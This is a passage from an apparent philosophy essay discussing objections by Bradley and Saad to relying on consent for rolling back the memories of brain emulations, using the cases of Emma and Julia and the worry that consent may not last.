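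Bradley and Saad are more sceptical about consent. They argue that Emma can't agree in advance to the process that shapes her into someone who would agree, and that her consent can't be informed while the company is deceiving her. They also argue that treatment that harms someone for other people's benefit, such as donating a kidney to a stranger, needs stronger evidence of consent. The first objection is much weaker for an emulation of an ordinary adult who understood rollbacks and agreed to them before anyone scanned her brain.

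Their remaining worry, that consent may not last, applies to Julia as well. She might agree on Sunday and change her mind on Thursday, once she has a friend she doesn't want to forget. If the operators go ahead, the restored Julia will remember agreeing but not objecting, so asking her afterwards whether she minds would not show whether she still consented when they restored her.
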